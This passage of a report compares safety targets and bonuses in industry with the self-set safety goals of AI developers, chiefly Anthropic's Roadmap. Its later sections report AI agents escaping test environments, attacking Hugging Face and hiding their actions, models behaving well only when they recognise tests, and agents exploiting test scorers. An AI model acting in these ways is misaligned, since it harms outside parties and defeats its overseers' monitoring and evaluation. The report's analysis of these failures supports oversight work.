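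Many employees also misunderstood what the bonus rewarded. At Ringhals, half of the possible 20,000-kronor bonus depended on quality goals that mostly concerned safety, but several people thought it depended entirely or mainly on production and on how much of the time the plant was running. At Forsmark, almost all of the plant's own bonus goals concerned safety, but most interviewees seemed to think that production decided the payment. Similarly, *Do rewards affect a company's safety performance?* (van de Ven, 2015) describes a company where safety was part of performance pay but the staff interviewed didn't experience it that way.

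A safety goal can't affect how people choose between safety and output if they don't know it exists. It might still influence the managers who write it. One person at Ringhals admitted they would have put less work into the department's goals if no bonus had depended on them.

Ringhals also shows that the wording of a target matters. An earlier bonus scheme there had favoured production, and the wording of its targets had made people inclined to report less. The plant changed the scheme so that its goals encouraged reporting. Interviewees now considered it unthinkable that anyone would hide an error for a bonus, though few people would admit otherwise in a study for the regulator. The new scheme also hadn't paid anything yet, so its effects were still largely expected rather than observed.

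In her doctoral thesis, *Promoting safety in organizations*, Mattson (2015) revisited the three schemes and concluded that they gave people little incentive to change their behaviour. Clear safety goals with a visible link to people's own performance looked more promising, and group goals looked better than individual or company-wide ones. GAO's interviewees described pressure to hide injuries, so a group goal for finishing repairs would be better than one for having few injuries.

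### Transocean's bonuses after Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean and working for BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. The explosion killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. Managers from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work.

The following spring, Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety by its injury statistics. Safety counted for a quarter of its executives' annual bonus. The board's pay committee reduced the safety part because of the deaths, but executives still received about two-thirds of the target amount for that part, so they lost only about 8% of their total target bonus.

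After public criticism, Transocean apologised for how it had described the year, and senior executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. As designed, the bonus formula measured the frequency and potential severity of incidents across a large company, so one catastrophe had little effect on the result. BP's injury rates had similarly not reflected the danger at Texas City.

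Transocean had imposed a harsher penalty the year before, when it withheld its executives' entire bonuses for 2009 after four workers died. This didn't prevent the disaster in 2010, although one case can't show whether such penalties make disasters less likely. A penalty for deaths gives managers a reason to ensure a particular check is done only if they already believe that skipping it could cause a death.

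### Boeing's larger weight for safety and quality

In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to allow a repair and put it back without the bolts that held it in place. Boeing soon based 60% of the annual bonus in its commercial aircraft unit on safety and quality. Previously, 75% had depended on financial results and 25% on operational goals, which included safety and quality.

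Changing the weights in this way reduces what the supervisor gains by skipping a check and increases what she loses if someone finds out. Suppose her original scheme had the old Boeing weights, with 30 points to gain and 20 to lose. If both amounts change in proportion to the new weights, the gain falls to 16 points (30 × 40/75) and the loss rises to 48 (20 × 60/25). Skipping would then lose her points on average if the chance of discovery exceeded one in three, whereas under the old weights she would have gained even if discovery were certain. At the original 25% chance of discovery, she would still gain 4 points on average, because the expected loss is 12.

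The 60% weight doesn't seem to have lasted long in that form. In early 2025, Boeing began basing bonuses on the performance of the whole company instead of each unit, to encourage people to work together. Mattson's findings suggest a drawback, since an aircraft mechanic has less influence over a company-wide score than over a smaller group's score.

After the accident, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month. It raised the cap to 42 only in October 2025, after reviewing the production lines. Unlike a bonus, a cap means nobody gains by rushing once the factory has reached it, because the factory isn't allowed to build any more.

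The increase suggests that the FAA thought the factory had improved, but it doesn't show that the bonus caused the improvement. Boeing also had a new chief executive, more inspections, and a strike of more than seven weeks that stopped production in 2024. Any of these, or building fewer aircraft, could have improved quality.

In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It said that a Boeing employee, wanting to meet the delivery schedule, had pressed a colleague to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague had found didn't meet the standards. The colleague's job was to certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The colleague had the authority to refuse but worked for the company that needed the delivery, so inspectors in this position also need protection from pressure by the people whose work they delay.

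### Microsoft's security bonuses

Software companies, like AI developers, can face a similar conflict between fixing security weaknesses and releasing products. In April 2024, a US government review board criticised Microsoft's security culture after hackers linked to China broke into officials' email accounts. The next month, Microsoft said that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with security. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, even if that meant delaying new features.

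Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress that one-third of the individual performance part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on security. Security determined a much smaller share of their total pay, because they also received bonuses for financial results and large awards of shares. In August 2024, Microsoft made security a priority in every employee's performance review. Managers could consider it when deciding on promotions, pay rises and bonuses.

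Nadella also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures, and the board roughly halved it to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose to about $79 million, mostly in shares. The cut was a public sign that he accepted responsibility, but it was small compared with his total pay.

The scheme was still running in April 2025, when Microsoft published a progress report on its security programme. Microsoft said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers had worked on the programme over 11 months. It rated five of the programme's 28 objectives as nearly complete and reported significant progress on another 11. These figures suggest a large shift of effort, but Microsoft chose the objectives and judged its own progress.

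In July 2025, hackers exploited weaknesses in SharePoint, a Microsoft program that organisations use to share documents, after the company's first fixes proved incomplete. The attacks reached hundreds of organisations. They show why a count of completed objectives needs an outside check, since attackers can exploit flaws that remain in the software however much of the programme is complete. This isn't proof that the bonuses failed, because the flawed code may have been written long before the bonuses began and nobody knows how many attacks the new work prevented.

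### What to put beside the production target

Giving safety a larger weight helps with ordinary trade-offs, such as whether to stop the line for a worn guard. It works best when the company also reduces the reward for output, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests. But the Swedish interviews show that people may not notice the weight, and Transocean's bonuses show how little a catastrophe can change a weighted score. The only evidence that larger weights prevent accidents comes from cases like Boeing's, where many other things changed too.

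A veto is better suited to dangers that no amount of output can justify. One kind of veto cancels a bonus after a safety lapse. This can deter lapses but also gives people more reason to hide them. Another kind lets someone stop the work before harm occurs, as the FAA did when it limited Boeing's production. The second kind gives people no new reason to falsify records afterwards, though they may still hide problems to avoid a stop. No study described here compares the two.

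The evidence for independent checks is somewhat broader. Caskey and Ozel's results on unions come from hundreds of firms but show only a correlation. At Texas City, outside consultants and auditors saw dangers that the injury figures did not show. Checks make penalties for skipping safety work more likely and false records easier to discover, but they achieve little if nobody has to act on the findings, as happened with BP's audits.

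The plant manager could let a maintenance inspector stop the line over a missing guard and pay the inspector from a budget that doesn't depend on output. He could also move the delivery date after a stop, so that the supervisor doesn't lose her bonus for a stop she was right to accept. If he holds her to the original date, she and her crew will have good reason to hide the next worn guard from the inspector.

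## What AI developers hold themselves and their staff to

A frontier AI developer can write its own safety targets, decide whether it has met them, and change them when they no longer suit it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the fullest record of this process. Since February 2026, it has published dated goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with a log of what became of each.

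Anthropic (2026) groups the goals into four areas. Security covers the theft of its models and tampering with them, and safeguards are meant to stop people from using the models dangerously. Alignment means making sure the models don't cause harm of their own accord, and policy covers proposals to governments. The public version of the document leaves out some details, but all full-time employees can read the full version.

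### Why Anthropic publishes dated goals

Anthropic calls the Roadmap a "forcing function", meaning that a public deadline should push people to do work they might otherwise put off. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the voluntary policy that requires the Roadmap, says this pressure might be necessary because large safety projects need several departments to cooperate and sometimes make sacrifices, and can conflict with commercial priorities. Zohar gives much the same reason for asking factory supervisors about safety.

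Anthropic's main evidence that this works comes from an earlier version of the policy. That version required stricter protections, known as ASL-3, for models that might help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons. In a post about the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) reports that this requirement led it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025. The employee who led the policy's rewrite believes that without the requirement, the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse, because the work depended on busy people in many departments.

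That is an insider's judgement, and there is no similar company without such a policy to compare Anthropic with. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had also said it would stop training or releasing models if it couldn't protect them adequately, whereas missing a Roadmap goal has no such consequence. The success of ASL-3 is therefore only limited evidence that the Roadmap will work. The same employee expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to provide enough pressure, but considers the question open.

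The earlier policy may also have distorted security work. Anthropic put a lot of effort into a few prominent measures, such as limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model. The employee worries that this drew attention away from many small, dull improvements. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern. The Roadmap now includes a goal for those smaller improvements.

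### Who answers for the goals

Anthropic's policy makes one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out and ensuring it has enough resources. The officer and the chief executive approve the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months. Each report must discuss changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company missed.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the company's directors, normally see a Risk Report only after the officer and the chief executive have approved it. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

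Staff therefore answer to managers who can reward or penalise them, but it is less clear whom Anthropic answers to. Under the policy, the Roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic can miss one without breaking the policy. It only has to maintain the Roadmap, report on it and set new goals when it meets old ones. Readers can criticise the company or take their business elsewhere, but they have no formal way to penalise it.

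About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer does not assess results, so they could confirm that Anthropic had reported on a goal even if the work had not made anything safer.

### What happened to the goals

The table combines the Roadmap's log with Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals the company has completed, changed or dropped. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave.

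| Goal | Date set | Target date | Result | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Apr 2026 | Completed, logged 2 Apr | It chose two projects and began work |
| Study an isolated, highly secure research environment | 2 Apr 2026 | 15 May, moved to 30 Sept 2026 | "Broadly achieved" | It moved staff to wider security improvements |
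| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 2 Apr 2026 | 30 Sept 2026 | Completed | The prototype runs on live systems |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Apr 2026 | Completed 29 Mar, with no follow-up goal | Other internal processes will provide enough pressure |
| Publish policy proposals | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Completed, logged 8 July | Its Advanced AI Framework met the goal |
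| Find weaknesses in safeguards as well as outside testers do | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | Completed 6 Oct 2026 | Its automated system matched or beat the best outside attempts |
| Check that training and behaviour fit Claude's Constitution | 19 Feb 2026, reworded 10 July | 1 Oct 2026 | Retired 19 Oct 2026 | It is reconsidering which alignment goals work best |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human help | Feb 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | Open | – |
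| Keep and analyse records of all critical AI development | Feb 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | Open | – |
| Make many smaller security improvements | Feb 2026 | 1 July 2027 | Open, extended in Oct | It is building data centres, so it added physical and platform security |
| Propose how governments can support evaluators inside companies | 19 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | Open | It replaces the earlier policy goal |
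| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 19 Oct 2026 | 15 Jan 2027 | Open | AI could speed up research faster than safety measures can adapt |

Anthropic set eight goals in February. By 19 October it had declared four complete and retired one, leaving three open. The Roadmap showed no further changes as of 24 November.

The number of completed goals means little because some were much easier than others. Two of the four required Anthropic only to choose some projects and write an internal report, and it had said from the start that it was highly confident of doing both. It met the policy goal by publishing a document in June that calls on governments to require testing, outside evaluation and disclosure from frontier AI developers (Anthropic, 2026). The proposals were supposed to be "ambitious", but Anthropic itself judged whether they were ambitious enough.

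The red-teaming goal was harder and better designed. Anthropic already paid outsiders for finding jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to give answers its safeguards should block. It aimed to build an internal method that did at least as well as all of them combined, and was only moderately confident that it could.

Anthropic tested the new automated system with eight questions about biological weapons on three generations of its classifiers, for 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the outside testers had taken weeks or months. Anthropic finished nearly three months early.

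This result is impressive, but the 24 comparisons cover only eight questions, so they are not 24 independent tests. If they were, having no losses would make it 95% certain that people would beat the system on fewer than about 12% of such questions. If the three results for each question always agree, there are effectively only eight tests, and the limit rises to about 31%. Anthropic also graded the comparison itself and had not yet published the detailed account it promised. Finding a weakness does not make the models safer unless someone fixes it.

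The security project is harder to judge. In May, Anthropic delayed the first phase by four and a half months so that staff could work on the smaller security improvements, which it expected to do more good. It had also begun to doubt that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. Moving staff between safety projects differs from giving up safety for a product launch, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's reason, and a company that was behind schedule could give the same one.

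The archive now lists the project as completed, although Anthropic says it did not focus on the physical security controls that the goal included. Someone who read only the status would miss this, though it is public in the log.

Anthropic stopped using a public target for its work on data retention. It finished its report three days early, and in May it decided not to set a new dated goal, although it was starting a major data retention project. Internal deadlines may be enough, but outsiders can no longer tell whether the project is late.

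### The alignment goal

Under the goal it retired in October, Anthropic was to keep the public version of Claude's Constitution up to date and check a sample of its training data against that document. It was also to test its models' behaviour, partly with interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. The company was to thoroughly test its own arguments for the models' safety too, probably by checking whether its methods could catch models it had deliberately trained to misbehave.

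Anthropic says it kept the Constitution current and made interpretability an important part of its assessments. It also tested its safety arguments with deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. Even so, the archive describes the goal as retired rather than missed. Anthropic removed the goal 18 days after the target date.

It had also stopped checking the training data routinely, because the checks found nothing its existing reviews had missed. That is a reasonable reason to end a duplicate check, but the process relied on Claude to spot conflicts with the Constitution. Finding nothing new could therefore mean that the data was sound or that Claude couldn't see the problem. Planting some known conflicts in the sample would have helped show which was true.

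In July, Anthropic changed its deadline for updating the public Constitution from 90 days after an internal revision to 90 days after deploying, internally or externally, a model trained on that revision. If it revised the document on 1 January and first deployed such a model on 1 June, it would have to publish by 1 April under the old wording and by 30 August under the new. Anthropic calls this a clarification. It makes sense for the public document to describe the models in use, but the change also gives Anthropic more time.

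Without this goal, the Roadmap has no dated target specifically for alignment, though the planned records of AI development should help detect misbehaving models. Alignment is probably the hardest of the four areas to measure. No target may be better than a poor one, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also suggests that staff may now shift their effort from alignment to the security and safeguards work that still has deadlines.

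### The pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company would protect it to a matching standard or pause. The third version, published on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. According to Semafor, an executive explained that it made little sense for one company to bind itself if competitors were "blazing ahead".

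Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. It also found its capability levels ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't enough to show that the risk was high either. Some of the protections that future models might need were more than any one company could provide. A study by the research organisation RAND had concluded that the strongest level of security for models was not currently possible.

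In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could have forced the company into a costly pause. A worker who loses a prize by reporting an injury has the same kind of reason not to report it. The employee who led the rewrite had felt this pressure, but didn't think it had led to unreasonable decisions.

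Anthropic's pledge to pause was weaker than many people thought. Later versions of the old policy let the company lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They still think that dropping the pledge makes it more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought more scrutiny than publishing a report that explains the decision.

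Anthropic's current policy still includes some narrower promises to delay models. The company will hold back a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections fall short of theirs. These promises don't cover the case where a close competitor has weak protections, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

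In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the whole policy is a plan rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic promises to make a strong argument for safety, but also decides whether its argument is strong. On this view, the old policy was valuable because it would have forced Anthropic to do something expensive or admit that it had broken its word.

The critics are right that a goal the company can revise at will provides weaker accountability, but Anthropic also revised its stricter rules after missing them. Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy lists four ways the company had fallen short of the first version by October 2024. For instance, it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because the short deadline had led teams to test often rather than well. That may have been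 sensible, but it was a large change relative to a three-day delay.

Removing the pledge also did not end disputes over where to set the threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers AI that can substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic thinks its models may give attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The company says the new wording describes the danger better. A company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold would also have reason to change it, and readers can't tell from the published text which motive mattered.

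### What outsiders have been able to check

Williams and Freund's view of the new policy improved as they studied it. They think the Roadmap and the Risk Reports make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing, and they prefer honesty about its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. Their main reservation is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public versions. They suggest it could at least promise a minimum number of staff or amount of money for each goal, which would help outsiders tell a change of priorities from neglect.

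METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, independently reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about AI that could automate research. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from such AI was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR published one review of the report as first received and another that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. A check on the conclusion alone would have missed the weak evidence, which could matter much more with a later model.

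Anthropic wasn't obliged to seek that review. The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has helped to double the rate of AI progress. Anthropic decides whether a model meets this definition, which it reworded in April and July 2026. The definition also determines when Anthropic's remaining promises to delay take effect.

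In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand an outside review. The Next Web reported that the trust had not used this power. Such a power can still influence people who expect someone to use it, but the effect will probably fade if nobody ever does.

The Risk Reports have been more candid than some critics expected. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admits being wrong to doubt them, because the August report revealed mistakes that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. This fits the view that milder consequences encourage honesty. The praise is warranted only if Anthropic hasn't left out the worst problems.

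In one of the disclosed failures, contractors used models in 133 million chats with the biological weapons filters switched off. The red-teaming goal measured how well Anthropic could find ways past its filters, and finding them doesn't help where the filters aren't running. As with the injury rate at Texas City, a good result on that goal could coexist with a serious failure that it didn't measure.

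### Targets at other developers

Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. The best-known frameworks mostly set conditions for developing or releasing a model, rather than goals with deadlines for safety work.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in areas such as biology or hacking. Models with "Critical" capability also need safeguards during development. A group of senior safety staff advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions and are overseen by a committee of the board. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

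Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also defines dangerous levels of capability. In the February 2025 version, a company governance body had to accept the case for a model's safety before general release. In its framework of the same month, Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce, and would not release one that posed a high risk.

In August 2025, xAI set a limit of less than 1 in 20 on the share of dangerous biology and chemistry requests its models answered in its tests. It also required that they lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. xAI planned to make named people responsible for particular risks.

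A numerical target is easier to check than a "strong argument", but it can also be easy to meet. Under this one, a model that lied in 490 of 1,000 such tests would pass. The developer could also train a model to do well on the benchmark without making it more honest elsewhere.

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, rated 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most companies did not state how much risk they would accept or what level of capability would make them pause. The ratings cover only what companies wrote down, so a firm's score could be higher or lower than its actual practice deserves.

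### What outside rules ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to covering safety climate. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, they should promote a healthy risk culture. Examples include leaders explaining the safety framework to staff, staff being able to challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys showing that people feel comfortable raising concerns.

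These are sensible things to look for, given the evidence from other industries. But the Code sets no target level or deadline for any of them, and companies can choose how to measure them. Staff may also give reassuring answers out of caution, as workers on the Indonesian building sites may have done.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is narrower, but the state can fine large developers up to $1 million for a violation. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any major change within 30 days. Anthropic uses a separate compliance document to meet such laws, so the legal duty to follow a framework doesn't necessarily make the company's Roadmap goals binding.

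On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor who reports to a board committee could help correct the weakness that Williams and Freund describe, in which a company grades itself. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

### Pay and evaluators inside the company

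Unlike Microsoft's security scheme, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not tie pay to whether Roadmap goals are met. Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a step towards selling shares to the public. Because the draft is confidential, outsiders cannot use it to check whether executives' pay depends on safety. US companies normally have to describe executive pay in a public prospectus before they sell shares.

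Tying pay to the Roadmap would give staff a stronger reason to finish the work on time. But it would also give the people who write the goals a reason to choose easy ones, and the people who judge progress a reason to call a partly finished project complete. Anthropic would need someone without a stake in the bonus to decide whether it had met each goal.

Evaluators who work inside the company could do this. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators deeper access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic's policy goal for December covers who should pay these evaluators, what they should be able to see and how to protect their independence.

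The policy's rules for outside reviewers of Risk Reports are a starting point. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success shouldn't depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers must keep trade secrets but can otherwise publish their criticisms. Evaluators inside the company would also need a way to get a response from someone with the power to act, such as a manager who can delay a release. BP's auditors had no way to get such a response.

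## How far the findings carry over to AI developers

Almost all the evidence on safety targets comes from workplaces where people handle machines, vehicles or patients. Some of it should apply to AI developers with little change, since their staff also have managers and deadlines. But the developers' main hazard is a product that changes every few months, many of their staff own valuable shares in the company, and software does a growing part of the work.

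### Rare failures in models that keep changing

The factory supervisor's crew of twenty has so few injuries that her yearly count is mostly luck. An AI developer can run a short test on a model a thousand times in a day, which removes most of the luck from measuring common failures, such as answering a dangerous question. The critics' complaint that the numbers are random is therefore much weaker for these failures.

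Rare failures are harder to rule out by testing. If a model gets through 1,000 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be up to about 3 in 1,000 by the rule of three, or 3,000 in a million uses. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million clean runs. That may be possible if each run is a short question, but if each run is an eight-hour task, it would take about 2,700 copies of the model running nonstop for a year.

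Hallowell and colleagues needed at least 100 months of injury data before a construction firm's past record was much use in predicting its future one. An AI developer would have replaced its model by then, so it can't assume, as a factory can, that its system works the way it did the year before. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026, oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches in three and a half years, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. That is one launch every three and a half months, and at that pace 100 months would span nearly 30 launches.

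A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Workers do the same when they expect an inspector, but inspectors can arrive unannounced. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 1% of real uses, but recognises 90% of tests and always follows the rule in those. It would then break the rule in only 0.1% of tests. The chance of finding no violations in 1,000 tests would be about 37%, although the model would break the rule about 10,000 times in a million real uses. If it couldn't recognise tests, the chance of finding no violations would be about 1 in 23,000.

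Running more tests doesn't solve this problem, because the rule of three puts an upper limit on the failure rate only under test conditions. In his resignation essay, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, Robinson called for new science to ensure that models make safe choices "when we aren't looking".

But models sometimes behave badly in tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An AI agent is a program built on a model that carries out long tasks by itself. The NPR story *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, carried by KJZZ, reports that OpenAI's agents also tried to hide what they had done that summer.

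A count of failures is only as reliable as the monitoring that produced it. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that OpenAI later reviewed its records and found other unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed. If monitoring catches only a quarter of failures, 1,000 apparently clean runs are compatible with up to about 12,000 failures per million runs.

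Developers also have to decide how to count cheating when they score a model's test results. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Suppose a model attempts 100 hacking tasks. It completes 50 properly, gets credit for another 20 by exploiting a flaw in the scorer, and fails 30. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the developer drops those 20 tasks. If the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards at 60%, the model needs them unless cheating counts as failure.

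When a model cheats on a test of hacking ability, a company that wants to launch it has a reason to count the attempt as a failure, because a lower score makes the model look safer. A plant manager has a similar reason to class a cut as first aid, which keeps it out of the injury rate. But exploiting a scorer is itself a kind of hacking, so the lowest score may be the least informative. The developer can reduce this temptation by choosing the scoring rule before the test and publishing the score under each alternative rule.

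Developers have one source of information that factories lack. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. A 2025 paper led by the researchers Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak argued that this offers a "rare glimpse" of how agents make decisions and that developers should preserve it, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. But designs that let a model work longer without writing anything down may perform better. Clean-looking reasoning would also be a bad target, because a developer could train models to write harmless-looking steps without changing what the models do.

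These problems make outcome targets for AI less trustworthy than they first appear. Process targets, such as having monitoring switched on during every test, are easier to verify, but AI safety has few established procedures to base them on. Cutting the power before every repair is known to protect a maintenance crew, while completing an approved set of AI tests may not be an effective safety method. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for careful thinking therefore matter more for AI developers than for factories. Staff would gain more from explaining their reasoning to a well-informed evaluator than from completing a checklist.

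### Launch dates and warnings

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to The New York Times, executives told them testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. They also said workers had raised other concerns about testing for months, and that managers had dismissed these concerns or acted too slowly.

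OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some development.

The New York Times saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, which is good evidence that they gave the warning. The claim that nothing changed rests on the employees' word, and the article doesn't show that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. The newspaper also discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

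If the account is right, the executives faced the same choice as the supervisor with a worn guard and a Friday deadline. The findings on competing targets should apply well here, because they depend on how people weigh certain losses against uncertain ones rather than on what the company makes. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems, so weak control of tests isn't limited to OpenAI.

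AI developers sometimes put safety ahead of a product release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. Staff findings helped bring about this costly decision, but OpenAI made it under intense public scrutiny, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do under less scrutiny.

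Complaints about incentives in AI companies predate these incidents. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who worked on fairness and related concerns in industry. The most common difficulties included a lack of accountability, badly informed trade-offs against performance, and incentives that didn't reward the work. Companies tended to act only under outside pressure. Interviewees said organisation-wide metrics were emerging but not yet widespread.

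Those interviews predate today's frontier models and mostly concerned unfair or harmful products rather than catastrophes. They also can't show whether the metrics changed anyone's conduct. But a workshop held to discuss the early results recommended letting people at several levels veto a decision.

A developer can also promise resources for safety and then put products first. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people, but the team reportedly never got it. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic promise a minimum of staff or money for each goal, but this would work only if someone checked that they arrived.

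### What shares do to the choice

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, a repost of an NPR story, puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each. If the estimate includes the seven founders, who each hold more than $20 billion, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. The holdings are presumably very unequal, so a typical employee may own much less.

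Suppose an employee owns $10 million of shares and helps decide whether to delay a model for more tests. A delay that lowered the share price by 2% would cost her $200,000, and a disaster that lowered it by 80% would cost her $8 million. The delay benefits her financially only if it reduces the chance of that disaster by more than 2.5 percentage points (200,000 ÷ 8,000,000).

| Reduction in the chance of disaster | Expected saving to her | Cost of delay to her | Financially worth it to her? |
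|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $80,000 | $200,000 | No |
| 2.5 points | $200,000 | $200,000 | Breaks even |
| 5 points | $400,000 | $200,000 | Yes |

An employee's shares give her a reason to avoid a disaster, but it is too weak, because she can lose no more than the shares are worth, however many people the disaster harms. Reducing the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% could be worth an enormous amount to everyone else and still cost her money. A bonus for completing safety goals would have to be very large to make up the difference. Many employees joined because they care about safety and may never do this calculation, but the sums are much larger than the factory supervisor's bonus.

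Anthropic's staff already held shares before the listing, so the listing didn't create this incentive. But the company now has a public share price that can react to its decisions every trading day. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that a safety decision that hurts profits will move the share price and give investors a reason to press the company. Anthropic will also now have analysts' forecasts to meet. Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at firms that only just met such forecasts, but they compared listed firms with one another, so their results can't show what listing itself does. Research on analyst coverage suggests that analysts could also help by asking about safety.

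Wealth may make some people more willing to act. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and someone with a few million dollars in the bank can afford to refuse an order or resign. But a company can also use shares to keep people quiet. OpenAI used to make departing employees sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. The practice became public in 2024 because one employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign.

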